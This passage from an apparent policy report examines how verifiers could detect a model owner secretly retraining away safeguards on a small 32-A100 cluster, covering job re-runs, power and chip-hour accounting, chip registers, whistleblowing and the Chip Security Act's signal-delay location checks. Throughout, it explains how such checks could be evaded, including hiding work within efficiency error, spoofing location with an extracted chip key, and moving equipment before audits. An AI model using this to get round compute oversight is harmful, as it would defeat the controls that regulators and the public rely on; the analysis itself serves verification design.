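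This could expose an owner who removes a model's safeguards through training but declares the job as something harmless, because the verifier's facility would have the data and could test it. However, the rule would have to require owners to declare small jobs, and the proposals in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* do not.

Re-running also requires the same program to give the same result twice. Small differences in rounding often prevent this, and a verifier that tolerates them gives a dishonest owner some room to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software that makes results repeatable, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact repetition also usually requires the same type of chip.

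A mixed fleet is awkward to check because a verifier checking work done on Huawei's Ascend chips might need some Ascend chips of its own, and it may suspect that Huawei has tampered with them. The verifier could ask the laboratory to convert the program for a chip the verifier trusts. It could also imitate the Ascend in software, which one expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* thought would take about 10,000 times as much computing. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using the distrusted chips anyway, with taps controlling everything that goes in and out. With any of these methods, the two sides need a building full of computers that both consider secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

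### Power meters and missing hours

Once a verifier knows which declared jobs are real, it can ask whether they account for all of the chips' time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates the chip-hours that the declared work should have taken as

*H* = *O* / (*s* × *e*)

where *O* is the number of operations in the declared work, *s* is the number a chip could perform in an hour at top speed, and *e* is the highest efficiency the owner could reasonably have reached. If the chips were on for much longer than *H*, the owner has to explain the difference.

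The main weakness of this estimate is that a small error in *e*, the site's efficiency, can hide the 32-chip job. Suppose the 10,000-chip site supplies 240,000 chip-hours in a day, and the verifier assumes an efficiency of 40% when the true figure is 41%. That error shifts the estimate by nearly 6,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what the 32 chips provide. To detect the job with confidence, the verifier would have to know the site's efficiency to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

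Power readings have a similar problem. At 400 watts each, 32 A100s draw about 13 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the servers.

| A100s at the site | Power for all the chips | Share used by 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 kilowatts | 32% |
| 1,000 | 400 kilowatts | 3.2% |
| 10,000 | 4 megawatts | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | 40 megawatts | 0.03% |

Ordinary variation would hide the job at the larger sites. When Meta trained Llama 3, for example, training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. A meter on each server would show much more clearly that the 32 chips were busy. But if the owner had declared a different job for those chips, the verifier would expect them to be busy and would need very detailed readings to tell one job from another.

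*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable now for finding large clusters, but finds no published study of how often it mistakes other computing for AI training. Software that combines power readings with other measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cloud data centres where nobody was trying to disguise it. Even perfect accuracy would not help much at an AI company, where many of the chips are supposed to be training AI.

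To stop forbidden training, Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could have fast links between its own chips and slow links to the outside, so that it could be used to answer customers' questions but not as part of a big training run. The 32-chip job would fit inside one such group, so the limit would not affect it.

### Registers and inspections

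Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and secret data centres can be hard to find. An international register could record each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would then check random samples of the registered chips until the chips were destroyed, perhaps with help from the location checks that some proposed laws would require.

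A physical count can reveal that chips are missing, as NVIDIA's count did at Megaspeed, but it does not show how the remaining chips have been used. A count would help catch the 32-chip job only if the owner had moved chips off the register to run it.

The rules for small numbers of chips therefore matter, because chips break and get lost, and 32 missing from a large fleet might not look suspicious. A register could require owners to hand over broken chips before removing them from the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that people with only a few chips could be exempt, which would avoid a great deal of intrusion but might leave a group of 32 chips unchecked. Chips sold before the register began are another difficulty, since someone would have to trace them through their past owners.

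Cloud companies' billing records already show who rented which chips and for how long, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these records ready to use for monitoring. A one-day rental of 32 A100s would appear in them, but so would many ordinary rentals that look the same. The records would not cover chips that a company runs for itself, and no single provider can add up a customer's rentals across different providers.

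### Buying back old chips

A government could also pay owners to scrap chips that cannot attest. Petrie and Aarne estimate, from Epoch AI's data, that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. The older chips can still do small jobs after that, so waiting for them to become obsolete would not solve the problem.

Buying the roughly one million A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would cost about $5 billion, assuming a price of $5,000 each. Even if a buyback programme collected 99.9% of them, about 1,000 would remain, enough for 31 groups of 32. These would probably include the chips that mattered most, since an owner with a secret use for its chips would not sell them.

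A narrower scheme, in which a regulator requires frontier companies to replace their A100s with chips that attest, might be more useful. It would at least reduce the uncovered hardware close to the most capable private models. Extending the requirement to newer chips whose security turned out to be inadequate would be much more expensive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calculates that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

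### Asking the staff

Frontier models take a lot of people to build. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. If a whole project broke the rules, many people could report it.

Removing the safeguards afterwards might involve only a handful. If *m* people know about the work and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

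*R* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With *q* at 1%, a secret shared by 287 people would come out about 94% of the time, but one shared by five only 5% of the time. If *q* were 10%, the chance with five people would rise to 41%. The real chance with five people could be lower, because a leader planning this would choose people who were unlikely to talk.

A good whistleblower programme is designed to raise *q*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests anonymous reporting, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between employees and the verifier, which would make it harder for an employer to cut off contact. Employees could also see, in confidence, some of what their company had declared. An engineer who knew about a job missing from the list would then have something specific to report. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

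These methods need little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart say they have strong precedent. But as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people may need to know about a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions training AI systems that do engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but someone would have to prevent similar training from undoing this.

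Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the owner's cooperation, but they are less useful when their own government is removing the safeguards. In that case, the evidence would have to come from a foreign agency or from an employee willing to take it to a court, a legislature or the press.

### Small sites that nobody declares

Thirty-two A100s fit in four servers and draw about as much power as two home car chargers, so a satellite would not pick them out. If nobody tells the verifier where they are, it cannot install a tap, seal a server or read a meter, and better equipment at declared sites would not help. Petrie and colleagues accept that some groups of chips will always be outside any hardware-based system, and they look to intelligence work to catch misuse that is too small for such a system to detect.

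An undeclared site still needs a model. If the weights are private, someone has to copy them from a site that holds them, probably a declared one with access logs, cameras and perhaps taps. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would be a large unexplained transfer. Releasing the weights only to attested chips would be a stronger safeguard, as long as the people under suspicion did not control the decryption key. Neither measure helps with weights that are already public or with copies taken before the checks began.

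The people involved may also reveal the work. Someone has to copy the weights, prepare the training examples, run the servers and use the result, and each extra person could leak it. Wider use also needs more chips. Running 100,000 copies takes 10,000 or more A100s, and a site that large is much harder to hide from suppliers, neighbours and foreign intelligence. But the original 32 chips could run a few hundred copies for a small group who trusted one another.

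## Does any law require AI chips to attest?

No US federal law appears to require AI chips to attest. The closest measure is the Chip Security Act, which Congress was still negotiating in early December 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. It would require checks that exported advanced AI chips have not ended up in countries such as China. These checks would establish where a chip is but not what it runs, so most of the gap in attestation coverage would remain even if the Act passed.

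It is less certain that no EU, Chinese or US state law requires AI chips to attest. The Chinese industry standard that took effect in May 2026 recommends but does not require some of the parts that attestation needs.

### The bill's progress

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill.

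On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other chip export bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days.

The bill has become weaker since 2025. This table compares the original, as reproduced on congress.wiki, with the March 2026 version and an amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga filed in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The details of the March version and some of the 2025 details come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who has no legal training but quotes the bill at length.

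| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| Method | Location verification on every exported chip | A choice, including on-site audits | A choice, including on-site audits |
| Rule on reporting failed checks | Required within 180 days | Required within one year | Optional |
| First study of stronger methods | After one year | After two years | After two years |
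| Must Commerce then require them? | Yes | No | No |

If the June version became law in December 2026, the first checks would be due in December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030. The Commerce Department could waive any requirement if it found that the checks unduly burdened US competitiveness, among other conditions. Negotiators may have changed these terms since June.

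### Which chips it would cover

The June text applies to chips and computers in certain export-control categories, and only if their makers design or market them for data centres. The duty begins when someone exports a chip, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country.

| Hardware | Would the June text cover it? |
|---|---|
| Any chip in a US data centre | No |
| New NVIDIA data-centre GPUs going abroad | Yes |
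| Google, Amazon and AMD accelerators going abroad | Yes, if they are in the same export categories |
| A100s and H100s already abroad | Apparently only if someone re-exports or transfers them |
| GeForce gaming cards | No |
| Huawei Ascend chips made and used in China | No |

The exemption for chips in the United States matters most. By Epoch AI's estimates, roughly 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China. The bill would cover only part of that, plus later exports. It would not require an American company to report anything about 32 A100s it owned in Texas, even if the company used them to remove a model's safeguards.

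A separate clause would let Commerce verify the owner and location of any covered chip that has been exported, and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify an international treaty on AI. The record would help with one part of the accounting problem, establishing how many chips exist, which attestation reports cannot show. But it would leave out chips in the United States and would not account for any chip-hours of work.

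### What would count as a check

Under the June text, Commerce could accept on-site audits, a location signal from the chip, a company's periodic statement that it still has all its chips, or any other check it found convincing. The text calls the company statements "attestations", but people would write them, without any signature from the chips.

A company based in the United States could use such statements for its data centres abroad if Commerce was satisfied that it kept secure and continuous control of the chips. Relying on these statements makes some sense for preventing smuggling, since a company like Microsoft is unlikely to sell its own servers on the black market. They would not protect against a company's leaders secretly retraining a model, because the leaders would be vouching for themselves and the statements would cover only whether the chips were still there.

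Rehman also objects that the bill requires "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. With enough warning, an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

The location signal works by timing. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its own key. The signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and the signal travels at *v* kilometres per second, the chip can be no farther away than

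*D* = *v* × *t* / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 kilometres of the landmark. Beijing is more than 4,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 40 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Malaysia. An owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows.

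Satellite positioning would be more precise, but its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers the delay method precise enough for enforcing export controls. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city.

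The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because a computer in Malaysia could then use the key to respond as if it were a GPU in China. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each GPU by small physical differences instead of by a key. This approach identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

A chip's signed reply to a landmark is a limited kind of attestation, since it proves which chip answered. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, but there seems to be no comparable demonstration on an A100, which lacks reliable attestation. The June text says it does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Owners of older chips would therefore probably have to rely on audits or company statements.

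The equipment would be fairly cheap. In a 2025 article about the bill, Transformer reported IAPS estimates that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The H100 demonstration used rented cloud servers, so even this much spending may not be necessary.

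### CSET's comparison

In October 2026 CSET published a study of ways to locate exported chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its researchers, told Tavenner that the team compared five methods: site visits by inspectors, owners mailing chips in for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and systems that locate the chip electronically, such as the delay method. The team wanted methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only site visits and the delay method met all four criteria.

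The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each of those two methods would find per dollar. Site visits did not find more per dollar than the delay method in any scenario. CSET still recommends visits as a supplement, particularly for following up a suspicious result, and says the delay method has serious limitations.

The result supports using the delay method to catch smugglers, but not to detect the removal of safeguards. A site visit might reveal an undeclared server or an employee willing to talk, but the simulations did not account for either. The delay method would show only that the chip was in the right place, even while it was running the forbidden job.

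Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises a related objection about smuggling. A GPU in Singapore would be in the same place whether it was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### NVIDIA's own tracking

NVIDIA has started to require some location checks without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States will have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional.

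The service uses server data and signal delays to check whether a chip is where it should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Customers can show the results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security when it audits them.

NVIDIA says its Fleet Intelligence service monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is a little over 1% of the 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Epoch AI estimates NVIDIA sold from 2022 to 2025. The monitored share of all NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs must be smaller, because the company has sold many more in 2026.

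The new requirement will raise the number, but NVIDIA has not announced when it starts, which GPUs it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Voltgrid News. Fleet Intelligence can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, so an H100's location data would come without a signed report from the chip. The requirement also does not apply to data centres in the United States, the largest American cloud companies or the AI developers that rent from them.

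### What the industry says

The chip industry opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, joined other trade groups in calling the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a study of whether the requirements were feasible. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's staff told him something different in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said their reaction when he raised technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Still, the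 H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's own announcement two weeks later make his account easy to believe, at least for newer chips.

Security is a more serious objection. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that adding location features could give attackers new ways into American chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that it forbids kill switches and backdoors. That slightly overstates the June text, which says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or anything that meaningfully undermines a chip's cybersecurity. A location check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, but any new firmware can contain mistakes.

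After the H20 dispute, the distinction may not reassure Chinese buyers. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If tracking drives customers to Huawei, more of the world's AI work will run on chips whose signatures the US government is unlikely to trust.

### Rules about use

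One US rule already goes beyond location. Since November 19, 2026, an overseas data centre has needed a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the limit as 12 million points of processing performance. US export rules normally calculate these points by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the arithmetic. An A100 has 312 × 16 = 4,992 points, so the limit would be about 2,400 A100s, and 32 A100s would use a little over 1% of the limit. The rule concerns who rents the chips, and a customer below the limit could presumably run any program on them.

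The June text of the Chip Security Act would also require Commerce, two years after enactment, to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of exported chips. Commerce could later require some of those methods, and software attestation might qualify as one. But the bill enforces export controls, so it still wouldn't cover a developer retraining its own model domestically.

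Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the licence would be checked before a chip could connect. This would come much closer to requiring attestation, because the chip would presumably have to prove its identity before doing any work. If the bill covered chips in the United States, it could apply to frontier developers as well as smugglers. A licensed developer could still use its GPUs to remove a model's safeguards, unless the licence also specified which software the GPUs may run and someone outside the company checked.
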